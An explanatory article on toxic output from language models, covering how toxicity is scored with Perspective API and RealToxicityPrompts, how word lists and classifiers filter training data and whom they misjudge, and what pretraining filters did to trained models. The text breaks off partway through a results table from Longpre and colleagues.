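# Why language models trained on filtered data still produce toxic text, and what toxicity tags can prevent

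## How a language model comes to write toxic text, and how this is measured

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting one small piece at a time. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, most of it from the web, and some of that writing insults, threatens or demeans people. The trained model can write the same way, sometimes even when continuing text that contains nothing offensive. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) called this "neural toxic degeneration" and introduced a test for it that researchers still use.

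Developers can change the training text in two ways. Filtering removes text that a rule or a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) marks as unwanted. The model never learns from that text directly, but it may learn enough from the rest to write something similar. Conditional tagging keeps the unwanted text and adds tags, which are special markers that label training text as "toxic" or "non-toxic". Whoever runs the finished model supplies the non-toxic tag, so that the model continues the way text with that tag usually continued in training.

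### From probabilities to text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019). The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of token x_t at position t, given all the tokens before it, is usually written P(x_t | x_<t).

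Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) gives the example of the opening "The men started to", which a model might continue with the men fighting and killing each other. Nothing in the opening calls for violence, but this is one of many possible continuations, and random draws will sometimes produce it. Because each token becomes context for the next, one hostile word makes further hostile words more likely.

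A model's measured toxicity rate also depends on its sampling settings. Many experiments use nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens, taking just enough of them for their combined probability to reach a set total such as 0.9. A slur with a tiny probability then cannot be chosen at that step.

### Pretraining, post-training and deployment

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model receives real text and predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. Formally, training reduces the sum of −log P(x_t | x_<t) over all the text. Predicting an insult well lowers this sum just as predicting a recipe well does. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not been trained as an assistant.

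GPT-2 is a base model of this kind. Its developers collected 40 GB of web text through links on Reddit and filtered out a list of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive communities. Gehman's team still estimated that 4.3% of the documents were toxic.

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on instructions paired with good replies. They then usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the assistant more likely to produce replies that the second model rates highly. After deployment, the weights normally stay fixed. The operator chooses the sampling settings and often writes a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every conversation. Users write the rest of the input.

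Post-training makes toxic continuations less likely, often much less likely. But softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so training alone can make toxic replies very rare and cannot rule them out. Measuring how rare they are, which is what matters in practice, requires a definition of toxicity that a program can apply to millions of texts.

### What a toxicity score means

Most experiments take their definition of toxicity from Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, built to help websites moderate comments. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive someone out of the conversation. The service gives each text a toxicity score between 0 and 1, along with separate scores for insults, threats, attacks on identity and a few other categories.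 Experimenters usually count a text as toxic if its toxicity score is at least 0.5. So when a paper reports that a model's output was toxic, it nearly always means that a particular classifier, on a particular date, scored the output above a threshold.

A mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a vicious remark in polite words, so the score does not measure how bad a text is. Perspective's documentation, as a user quotes it on GitHub, describes a score of 0.8 as meaning that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. Gehman and colleagues likewise treated the score as a probability. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) disputes that interpretation. It points out that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection in which half the texts were toxic, a proportion not found in any real body of text.

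Suppose the scores are perfectly calibrated on such a half-toxic collection, so that among texts that score 0.8, toxic ones outnumber non-toxic ones by 4 to 1. In a collection where only 2% of texts are toxic, the odds for a text with the same score become 4 × 2/98, or a probability of about 7.5%. Scores are a reasonable way to compare two models if the same version of the classifier rates both, but they do not convert directly into a rate of harm. The classifier's own errors, such as high scores for harmless sentences that mention a minority, are a further problem.

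Toxic wording also differs from compliance with harmful requests. A model that politely explains how to poison someone has complied, but its reply may score close to zero for toxicity, while a model can refuse the same request with a string of insults. Researchers measure compliance with the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils, and papers on "safety" often report only that rate.

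In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) measured compliance with harmful requests separately from toxicity. They compared ordinary assistant models with versions further trained to reason step by step. To test compliance, they used adversarial prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. To test toxicity, they had the models respond to 1,200 toxic openings and scored the responses with Perspective. Both measures got worse in some of the reasoning models, but the two can also diverge, so a low attack success rate is not by itself evidence that a model's language is civil.

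### RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman and colleagues took sentences from an open recreation of GPT-2's training data, a large collection of English web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They scored the sentences for toxicity with Perspective and picked 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, 100,000 in all. This deliberately over-represents toxic sentences, which are uncommon on the web. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens long on average, as a prompt. When they scored the prompts on their own, about 22,000 were rated toxic and 77,000 non-toxic.

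For each prompt they had a model write 25 completions of up to 20 tokens, with nucleus sampling at 0.9, and summarised the scores in two ways:

- Expected maximum toxicity: take the highest score among the 25 completions of a prompt, then average this over all prompts.
- Toxicity probability: the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 completions scores 0.5 or more.

Both measures describe something close to the worst case rather than the share of completions that are toxic, though readers often mistake the second for that share.

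The team tested five models that had not been treated to reduce toxicity. They included GPT-2, its predecessor GPT-1, which was trained on books, and its successor GPT-3. Another was CTRL, which was trained on text labelled by source, so a user can ask it for text in the style of linked web pages or Wikipedia.

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
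| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-1 | 0.58 | 60% | 0.78 | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 48% | 0.75 | 88% |
| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 50% | 0.75 | 87% |
| CTRL, web marker | 0.52 | 50% | 0.73 | 85% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia marker | 0.49 | 44% | 0.71 | 82% |

So for nearly half of the harmless openings, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic completion in 25 attempts. The similarity between GPT-2 and GPT-3 is notable, since GPT-3 was about a thousand times larger; size alone did not help. The Wikipedia row bears on tagging. With no prompt at all, the Wikipedia marker made CTRL's output markedly less toxic than that of the other models. Once a prompt from the web followed the marker, most of the advantage disappeared. (Gehman and colleagues also tried explicit toxicity tags on GPT-2, with a small effect.)

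These figures describe base models from 2018 to 2020, not current assistants. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, compared base and post-trained versions of the same open models. For Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, post-training cut what they call "toxicity probability" from 20% to under 3% on non-toxic prompts, but only from 99% to 63% on toxic ones. These percentages can be compared with each other but not with GPT-2's 48%, because they define the term differently.

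That is probably why researchers now tend to focus on hard prompts. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) uses about 1,200 "challenging" prompts from the dataset and English prompts from a newer collection that covers 17 languages. Kini and colleagues tested their 1,200 toxic openings with a neutral system prompt, with one that encouraged toxicity, and with one that forbade it. The models in these studies are mostly small and open. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026), for example, covers assistants with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Kini and colleagues list the developers' reports on Qwen3 and Claude Opus 4.6 among those without any toxicity evaluation. As a result, there is little evidence about toxic wording in the largest commercial models.

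Toxicity scores from different years are also hard to compare, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective, sometimes without announcing it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the same 2020 prompts in February 2023, and the number classified as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They also rescored the models' completions in HELM, a public benchmark that used 1,000 of the prompts with five completions each, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place out of 37. A newer method can therefore look better than an older one only because a more lenient version of the classifier scored it.

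Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the service will stay active until December 31, 2026, after which nobody will be able to repeat even that check. Hartmann and colleagues have published the service's scores for 5.9 million texts as a fixed reference. Some newer tests, such as *TriEval* (2026), instead use a language model as the judge, so experimenters need to record the model's version and the instructions it was given.

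### What a small rate amounts to

Suppose each completion of a prompt independently has a 2% chance of being toxic. The chance that 25 completions are all clean is 0.98^25, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one toxic completion is about 40%. With HELM's five completions, the chance for the same model would be 1 − 0.98^5, or a little under 10%. Toxicity probabilities are therefore comparable only if they use the same number of completions per prompt.

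Real prompts also differ in risk. If half of them carried a 4% risk per completion and the other half none, the average would still be 2%, but the toxicity probability would drop from 40% to 32%, because the toxic completions would fall on fewer prompts. GPT-2's toxicity probability of 48% corresponds to a rate of about 2.6% per completion if all prompts were equally risky, and to a higher rate if they were not. Surana and colleagues measured the per-completion rate directly by taking one completion per prompt from the same small GPT-2. They used prompts they describe as non-toxic, and 4.2% of the completions scored above 0.5. The two results are roughly consistent, although the prompts and probably the classifier version differed. Perhaps one in every 25 to 40 of GPT-2's completions was toxic.

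The same calculation applies to a deployed service at a much larger scale. If 1 reply in 100,000 is toxic and the service gives a million replies a day, it will produce about 10 toxic replies a day, or 3,650 a year. The probability of a day without any is about e^−10, or 1 in 22,000.

A test of ordinary size would probably miss this rate. Sampling 25 completions for each of 1,200 prompts gives 30,000 completions. If 1 in 100,000 completions is toxic, there is a 74% chance that the sample contains none. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 completions with no toxic ones. Provocative prompts raise the rate and so reveal failures sooner, but the measured rate then applies only to provocative prompts, and the rate in ordinary traffic remains unknown.

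## What toxicity classifiers catch and miss

Developers have to decide which training text is toxic before they can filter or tag it. Training sets run to trillions of tokens, so people can read only a tiny sample and a program has to classify the rest. If the program misses a toxic sentence, the sentence stays in the filtered data or receives a non-toxic tag. If it flags a harmless sentence, a filter deletes it, while a tagging system presents it to the model as toxic.

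### Blocked addresses and word lists

The crudest filter drops every page whose web address matches a list of blocked sites, without using the page's text. According to *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), the makers of FineWeb, an open collection of web text, used such a list, and so did Meta for its Llama 3 models. These lists can remove a lot of pornography, but they miss abusive comments under newspaper articles because newspaper sites are not on the lists.

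Address lists don't use a score, but someone still has to decide when a site is bad enough to block. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) gives one such rule for the open training set of the same name, which contains three trillion tokens, some from Reddit. The dataset leaves out 26,123 Reddit communities that were banned or "not safe for work" (NSFW, mostly sexual material), and any community where more than 10% of posts carried the NSFW label.

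A word-list filter usually rejects any text that contains even one listed term. The best-known example is the Shutterstock lexicon, a list of mostly sexual words that Google's researchers used to clean a web collection called C4. "Sex" is on the list, so the filter treats a sentence about sex education like one from a pornographic site. HateBase, a list of racist and misogynist terms, also matches ordinary language. When Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) ran a refined version of it on ordinary web pages in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, the five most frequent matches included "slave", "of white" and "married to". A filter built on this list would delete history lessons and wedding announcements but miss misspelled slurs and insults that use unlisted words.

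### Small trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from examples which words tend to occur in toxic text. Soldaini and colleagues trained two for Dolma, one for "hate" and one for "NSFW" content, on Jigsaw's public set of comments that people had labelled for toxicity. They used fastText, a method fast enough for trillions of tokens. In essence, fastText assigns each word a list of numbers (a vector), averages the vectors of all the words in a sentence, and computes a score

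s = σ(w · v + b),

where v is the average, w and b are weights learned from the labelled comments, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A word that occurred mainly in toxic comments pushes the score up wherever it appears.

A classifier that averages word vectors ignores word order. "He is not rude, you are just stupid" and "You are not stupid, he is just rude" contain the same eight words, so they get the same score, although only the first insults the reader. Developers can add vectors for short word sequences, which helps with phrases such as "not stupid" but not with text whose meaning depends on the previous sentence or on who is speaking.

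The developer then chooses a threshold. Dolma's developers, who made one of the best-documented training sets, applied their classifiers to each sentence separately and tried two very different thresholds. A threshold of 0.4 removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the text, while 0.0004 removed between 29.1% and 34.9%. Test models trained on the more strictly filtered text generally did better on ability tests, but the developers chose the permissive threshold of 0.4 to keep enough tokens, not on the basis of how much toxicity is acceptable.

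Thresholds also differ between filtering and testing. When Stranisci and Hardmeier tested Perspective as a filter, they followed earlier research and used a threshold of 0.8, while 0.5 is usual for testing model output. A sentence that scores 0.6 would pass their filter into the training set but count as toxic if the trained model wrote it.

What a classifier catches also depends on how much text it scores at once. If it scores a whole page, it can miss one vicious paragraph among twenty harmless ones. Scoring single sentences avoids this but removes the context, and a filter that then deletes an insult from a conversation may leave the angry replies.

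### Language models as judges

A large language model can take a whole page and written instructions that define toxicity as input, so its answer can depend on context, such as whether the page attacks a group or reports an attack. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) wrote a prompt that separates "topical" pages, which deal with a harmful subject, from "toxic" pages, which have harmful intent. They also trained a smaller model, HarmFormer, to filter web text.

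Developers use smaller models because running a large one on every document would take too much compute. Reflection, which develops open models, started from 97 billion distinct web documents for its model Beam (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). At a tenth of a second per document, one copy of a large model would need about 300 years to judge them all. Developers can instead have a large model label a sample and train a small classifier on the labels. Reflection did this for text quality, with several hundred thousand labelled documents.

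Reflection also compared two small classifiers trained on the same labels, fastText and one of its own design. It tested them on hand-picked difficult documents, including well-written pages on taboo subjects. FastText ranked a random good document above a random bad one with probability 0.75, and Reflection's own classifier did so with probability 0.91; guessing would give 0.5. These figures concern quality rather than toxicity, but they suggest that better labels alone do not fix the weaknesses of averaging words.

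*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) reports that language models used as judges generalise well to new kinds of toxic text, but that their confidence is often badly calibrated and their judgements fit some cultures better than others. A judge's instructions also affect how toxic a text must be before it is flagged, even though they set no explicit threshold. Qwen3Guard, a judge from Alibaba, can label text "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and its users must decide what to do with the controversial text.

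### What developers say they filter

Beam shows how little a developer may disclose about safety filtering. Reflection explains in detail how its quality rules and classifiers reduced 47 trillion tokens of deduplicated English web text to 6.7 trillion, but it covers safety filtering in one paragraph. It removed NSFW content, removed or masked personal data, and plans to add detectors for individual harms. Reflection names no toxicity classifier and gives no threshold in that paragraph. NSFW usually refers to sexual material, so it is unclear whether Reflection also removed insults and hate speech.

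Stranisci and Hardmeier found the same vagueness in a survey of 55 technical reports on language models and their data. They recorded a toxicity classifier for only four model families, among them Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and OLMo, which was trained on Dolma. For ten models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral, they found no mention of filtering harmful text. Google mentions using rules and classifiers against "harmful or low-quality content" for Gemma but gives no further detail. Meta detected toxic text in the data for Llama 3 but kept it and used the information later. The earliest models in the survey had no such filters, and a second group of developers published theirs for others to examine. Most recent developers rely on post-training and publish little about the data. The survey covers reports up to about 2024. Beam is only one later example, but it fits the trend.

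A developer who reports "safety filtering" may not mean filtering for toxic language. DeepMind filtered the data for its model Gopher with Google SafeSearch, which mainly detects pornography. Anthropic has described a filter that scores each document for harmfulness and removes those above an adjustable threshold, but this filter is meant to keep dangerous capabilities out of the model.

### How much a filter leaves behind

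Suppose a training set has one trillion tokens and 1% of them, or 10 billion, are toxic. A filter that catches 95% of the toxic text still leaves 500 million toxic tokens. At about three quarters of a word per token, that is 375 million words, or roughly four thousand novels.

If the same filter wrongly flags 2% of the clean text, it also removes 19.8 billion clean tokens, twice the number of toxic tokens it removes. Two thirds of the text it deletes is clean because clean text is so much more common than toxic text.

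In general, let N be the number of tokens, p the toxic share, r the share of toxic text that the filter catches, and f the share of clean text that it flags by mistake. Then N·p·(1 − r) toxic tokens remain and the filter deletes N·(1 − p)·f clean ones. The clean losses exceed the toxic removals once f is larger than r·p/(1 − p), which in this example is just under 1%. A lower threshold raises both r and f. The following figures are invented, but the pattern is typical:

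| Threshold | Toxic text caught | Clean text flagged | Toxic tokens left | Clean tokens lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient | 80% | 0.5% | 2 billion | 5 billion |
| Middle | 95% | 2% | 500 million | 20 billion |
| Strict | 99% | 10% | 100 million | 99 billion |

Moving from the middle threshold to the strict one removes another 400 million toxic tokens, but it also removes 79 billion clean ones, about 200 for each toxic token.

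A second filter helps less than its catch rate suggests, because two classifiers trained on similar comments tend to miss the same sentences. If the second filter also caught 95% of toxic text, and its misses were independent of the first filter's, it would cut the remaining 500 million tokens to 25 million. Since their misses tend to overlap, more than 25 million would remain, mostly text that is hard for such classifiers to detect, especially hostility without hostile words.

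### Hostility without hostile words

"How brave of her to apply for a job that involves thinking" is an insult made entirely of ordinary words. A word list would miss it, and a classifier that averages words probably would too, because "brave", "job" and "thinking" mostly occur in harmless sentences. Dan and colleagues group sarcasm, condescension and microaggressions (small slights against members of a group) under implicit toxicity. People also find implicit toxicity harder to label than slurs and open insults, so classifiers have fewer reliable examples to learn from.

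Some sentences are toxic only in certain contexts. "You should go back to where you came from" is good advice to a hiker who has taken a wrong turn, but it is hostile when someone says it to an immigrant. A filter that scores each sentence separately cannot distinguish the two uses because it does not use the surrounding text.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this text might get past current filters. They applied four pretraining filters to web sentences that mention people's gender or origin: the Shutterstock and HateBase lists, Dolma's classifier, and HateBERT, a language model retrained on posts from banned Reddit communities. They then gave the sentences to three language models used as safety judges: Meta's Llama Guard, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard. Of the 257,210 sentences that no filter flagged, MD-Judge put 2,948,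 a little over 1%, in its category for toxic language and harmful depictions of groups.

Some of those 2,948 verdicts are surely wrong, so the number is not a count of missed toxic sentences. One sentence in the sample accuses an American party of letting in masses of foreigners under the guise of asylum to win votes. All four filters passed it and all three judges called it unsafe, but the team's human annotators treated it as a political view that training data should contain. Someone has to decide whether such a sentence counts as toxic before anyone can say whether a classifier labeled it correctly.

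### Harmless text that classifiers flag

Many false alarms come from accidental patterns in the labelled comments a classifier learns from. If most of the comments containing the word "gay" are insults, the classifier will treat the word itself as evidence of toxicity. "I am a gay man and I teach maths" will get a higher toxicity score than "I am a man and I teach maths". The same happens with other minorities whose names often appear in abuse.

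Classifiers can also misjudge reclaimed words. "Queer" was once mainly an insult, and many people now use it to describe themselves. In Stranisci and colleagues' sample, automated systems flagged a sentence from a review that praises two queer characters and compares one to a late activist. The annotators would have kept the sentence. The meaning of a reclaimed word often depends on who is using it, and the classifier has no information about the speaker.

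Classifiers misjudge dialect partly because of how people label the training examples. African American English has its own grammar ("she be working late" means she usually works late) and its own uses of words that sound rude elsewhere. An annotator who doesn't know the dialect may label a friendly remark as hostile, and the classifier then learns the mistake.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, examined what such errors do to a model. They made GPT-2 less toxic with several methods, including further training on non-toxic text and steering the model's output. The detoxified models became worse at predicting text in general, and the decline was larger for African American English and for text that mentions minorities. People who write in the dialect, or who write about minorities without hostility, would therefore get a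 less useful model. Xu's team traced the problem to toxicity datasets in which dialect features and identity words happen to coincide with toxic labels. The study tested an old model and methods applied after pretraining, so it does not show how large the effect of a pretraining filter would be, but such filters rely on classifiers with the same kinds of errors.

Quotation and reporting cause trouble for a different reason: the text does contain toxic words. "A fan called the referee a worthless idiot, and the club has apologised" reports an insult without insulting anyone. If a sentence-level filter removes it, the article no longer explains what the club apologised for. Court records, histories of racism and advice for victims of bullying all contain many sentences like this. Mendu and colleagues' distinction between topical and toxic pages covers this case, but applying it requires a classifier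 that can use the whole page.

Other false alarms have no obvious social pattern. Of the four filters in the 2026 audit, only Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence explaining how doctors scrape a little skin off a wart to examine it.

### Languages other than English

Most labelled examples of toxic text are in English. Jigsaw's multilingual dataset, for instance, has English comments for training and comments in six other languages for testing. Classifiers built on multilingual language models can apply some of what they learn from English to other languages, but Dan and colleagues find that this works unevenly, and worst for languages with little text on the web. Idioms and reclaimed words often have no English equivalent, so a classifier may miss a local insult and flag a harmless local expression.

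Toxicity is also harder to detect when people switch languages within a sentence or write Hindi or Arabic in Latin letters, because a classifier may split the words into fragments that were rare in its training data. The newer version of Perspective works on characters instead of word pieces, partly to handle unusual spellings.

A developer can also translate text into English and use a mature English classifier. This can work about as well as using a multilingual classifier, but translation may soften an insult or add one. Dolma avoids the problem by including only pages that a language detector rated as probably English, a filter that removed 61.7% of the data by size. Developers who want a multilingual model can't filter out other languages this way. In Beam's training mix, 5% of the tokens, or about 1.2 trillion, came from multilingual web pages.

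### Two audits of pretraining filters

Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters on the same text. They drew five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and used software to find the people named in them. They linked the names to Wikidata, an open database, to get each person's gender and origin. This produced about 128,000 mentions per sample, and two thirds were of Western men. They counted the mentions that each filter would remove. In their table, "post-colonial" refers to people from former colonies and to certain minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

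| Filter | Rule for removal | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shutterstock list | one listed word | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase list | one listed word | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API | score of 0.8 or more | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's fastText | labelled as hate speech | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
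| profanity-check | score of 0.8 or more | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality, by likeness to Wikipedia | below quality threshold | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality, by likeness to pages shared on Reddit | below quality threshold | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

All five filters aimed at harmful text removed one of the two groups of women most often. The difference is negligible with Perspective, but Dolma's classifier removed Western women three times as often as Western men. Among Western women, the filters removed pornographic actors most often, so part of the gap comes from removing pornography, which many developers intend. The sample covers only people well known enough to have a Wikidata entry, so it provides little evidence about how filters treat private individuals or writing about groups.

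The classifiers differed widely in how many sentences they flagged and which ones. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and Dolma's classifier 2,649. Profanity-check flagged 90% of the sentences that Perspective did, but only 35.8% of those that Dolma's classifier did. Profanity-check and Dolma's classifier both flagged only about a quarter of the sentences that at least one of them flagged. Two developers could therefore both truthfully report that they had removed toxic text with a trained classifier, even though they had deleted mostly different sentences.

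Quality filters were no substitute for filters that target harmful text, because hateful pages can be well written and much of the text that quality filters delete is only clumsy. The filter based on Wikipedia removed 15% of all sentences but kept at least 90% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful. The stricter one removed 45% of all sentences and kept 69.3% of the harmful ones. Both therefore removed harmful sentences less often than other sentences, and the stricter filter raised the share of harmful sentences in the remaining text by about a quarter (69.3/55 ≈ 1.26).

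Stranisci and colleagues' later audit covered transgender people, women and world regions. Its percentages refer to 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they show how the systems differ on suspicious text, not how often a filter removes an ordinary mention. The Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mention transgender people and 48.5% of those that mention cisgender people (people who are not transgender). For women and men, the figures were 61.4% and 47.3%. The three language-model judges showed gaps in the same direction. HateBase showed the reverse for transgender people, 3.5% against 5.7%, because its list contains no slurs aimed at them, so its lower rate reflects a failure to detect one kind of abuse.

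In the most extreme result, the Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mention Central America, while Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1%. Such a high rate from a list of sexual words suggests that the sample contained a lot of sexual advertising, so the result is weak evidence of bias against ordinary writing about the region.

The audit measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Two of the three judges agreed with the Shutterstock word list more than one might hope, at about 0.5, and all three agreed only weakly with the other filters. Llama Guard agreed less with the other two judges (0.30 and 0.34) than they did with each other (0.60). Many of its flags were for privacy and intellectual property, which are unrelated to rude language.

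Finally, two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters had flagged and 91.3% of the text that the judges had flagged. These are not error rates for the filters in normal use, because the team deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. It also asked the students to weigh the harm of keeping a sentence against the harm of removing it, not to judge whether it was toxic. The students gave the same answer for 85% of the sentences, but both usually chose to keep the text, so they would often have agreed by chance. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46.

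## What removing toxic text changes in the trained model

Audits count the sentences that a filter would delete. To find out how those deletions change a model, researchers have to train at least two models that differ only in their data and compare what the models write. Each filter setting needs its own pretraining run, which is expensive, so few such experiments exist. The best-known ones date from 2021 to 2023 and use models with about 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than today's leading systems.

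### Filtering by toxicity score

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, which had already been filtered with its own word list, and three more on versions of C4 without the documents that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 respectively. They tested all four models on RealToxicityPrompts, taking 25 completions per prompt, and also had them write without a prompt. The last three columns give the toxicity probability.

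| Training data | Documents kept | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4 | 100% | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| C4, scores above 0.2 removed | 85% | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| C4, scores above 0.1 removed | 57% | 11% | 20% | 56% |
| C4, scores above 0.05 removed | 22% | 4% | 17% | 41% |
| C4, with a check on the output | 100% | 1% | 5% | 31% |
| C4, scores above 0.05 removed, with a check on the output | 22% | 1% | 1% | 8% |

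Filtering lowered toxicity, and stricter filtering mostly lowered it further. Assuming that all prompts in a group carry the same risk, the strictest filter cut the share of toxic completions from 2.3% to 0.7% on non-toxic prompts and from 7.8% to 2.1% on toxic ones.

But toxic output did not disappear. Even the mildest filter removed the 0.6% of C4 documents that score 0.5 or more for toxicity, plus roughly another 14% of the collection. The resulting model still wrote something that Perspective rated toxic for 28% of the harmless prompts. Some insults surely survived inside long documents with low overall scores. Toxic prompts also undid most of the benefit. The most strictly filtered model produced toxic text for 41% of them, about as often as the unfiltered model did for harmless prompts (44%).

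Checking the output worked better than any of the filters. For the last two rows, a second classifier scored each completion, and the model generated another, up to four times, until one scored below 0.01. If none did, the software returned the lowest-scoring one. This method needed no change to the training data and combined well with filtering.

Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, used a language model instead of Perspective to choose which documents to remove. They wrote short statements typical of the views they wanted to exclude, such as white supremacist slogans. For each document d and statement t, the model computed log P(t | d), the log-probability that t would follow the opening of d. A high value suggests that the document expresses similar views. The team removed 3.7% of its data this way, and models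 trained on the rest had lower maximum toxicity scores than models trained with a word-list filter alone. But the method was imprecise. Eleven colleagues read a sample and judged 9.4% of the documents proposed for removal harmful and 83% harmless.

### What human raters made of the remaining toxicity

Welbl's team used Perspective both to select the training text and to score the results, so they also had people judge the output. At least three annotators read each continuation and said whether it added to the toxicity of its prompt. The annotators confirmed that the treated models were less toxic on average, though agreement among them was only moderate (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

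However, high Perspective scores were a less reliable sign of toxicity after filtering. People judged far fewer of the continuations scoring above 0.75 to be toxic than the scores suggested, and the gap grew as the team applied stronger measures. After the strongest measures, most of the continuations that Perspective rated as probably toxic were false alarms. Of the strictest-filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

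A classifier's flags become less reliable as toxic completions become rarer. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of toxic completions and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. If 2% of completions are toxic, about 79% of its flags are correct. If treatment cuts the toxic share to 0.3%, only 35% are correct, although the classifier has not changed. A developer who keeps lowering the toxicity score from there will mostly be removing harmless text, including harmless text about gay people.

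### What the models lost

A model's loss is the average of −log P(x_t | x_<t) over all tokens, so a lower loss means better prediction. Welbl's strictest filter raised the loss on the least toxic test documents from 2.30 to 2.47, so the model gave the correct next token about 16% less probability on average. On the most toxic documents, the loss rose from 2.62 to 3.52, a drop in probability of about 59%. Overall, the filtered model predicted text roughly as well as an unfiltered one a third of its size. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, filtering lowered accuracy from 50.1% to 34.9%.

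Filtering worsened the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors about equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414. After filtering, it did worse on the sentences about women. Among the ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest to predict, but predictions for it worsened the most. Tweets in African American English were already harder to predict than tweets in white-aligned English (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened that gap. Xu's team had found similar harm from methods applied after pretraining, and Welbl's team found it with pretraining filters too.

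A small change in loss can also hide a bias. Suppose an output check accepts each text x with a probability a(x) of at least ε. The model then produces x with probability P(x)·a(x)/Z, where P(x) is the probability without the check and Z is the overall acceptance rate, which is at most 1. This is at least ε·P(x), so the loss per token on a text of n tokens rises by at most −ln(ε)/n. A check that discarded 99 out of 100 texts about actresses would therefore raise the loss on a 100-token text about an actress by at most 0.046. The model would almost stop writing about actresses, even though its loss would barely change. Welbl and colleagues warn that similar problems may affect filtered training data, so a small gap in loss doesn't prove equal treatment.

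Filtering did less damage to the model's internal information about toxicity. The team trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise toxic text from the model's internal activations. After the strictest filtering, the probe's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.78 to 0.73. The model could still represent the difference between toxic and civil language after training on almost no toxic text.

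### Toxicity filters and quality filters

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran a larger comparison in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They pretrained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on variants of two datasets. One was C4, this time without its word-list filter, and the other was the Pile, a mixture of web pages, books, research papers and code. They measured toxic output with RealToxicityPrompts and with prompts about gender, race and religion. They also trained each model further on labelled examples of toxic text and tested how well it recognised new ones.

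One filter removed documents with high Perspective scores. The other removed "low-quality" documents, meaning those unlike Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. The team also reversed both filters, removing the least toxic or the highest-quality text. The last two columns show the average percentage change from a model trained on unfiltered C4.

| Text removed from C4 | Data kept | Toxic output, non-toxic prompts | Toxic output, toxic prompts | All toxic output | Recognition of toxic text |
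| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 41.8 | 84.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 94.9% | 40.3 | 81.1 | −9.0 | −0.9 |
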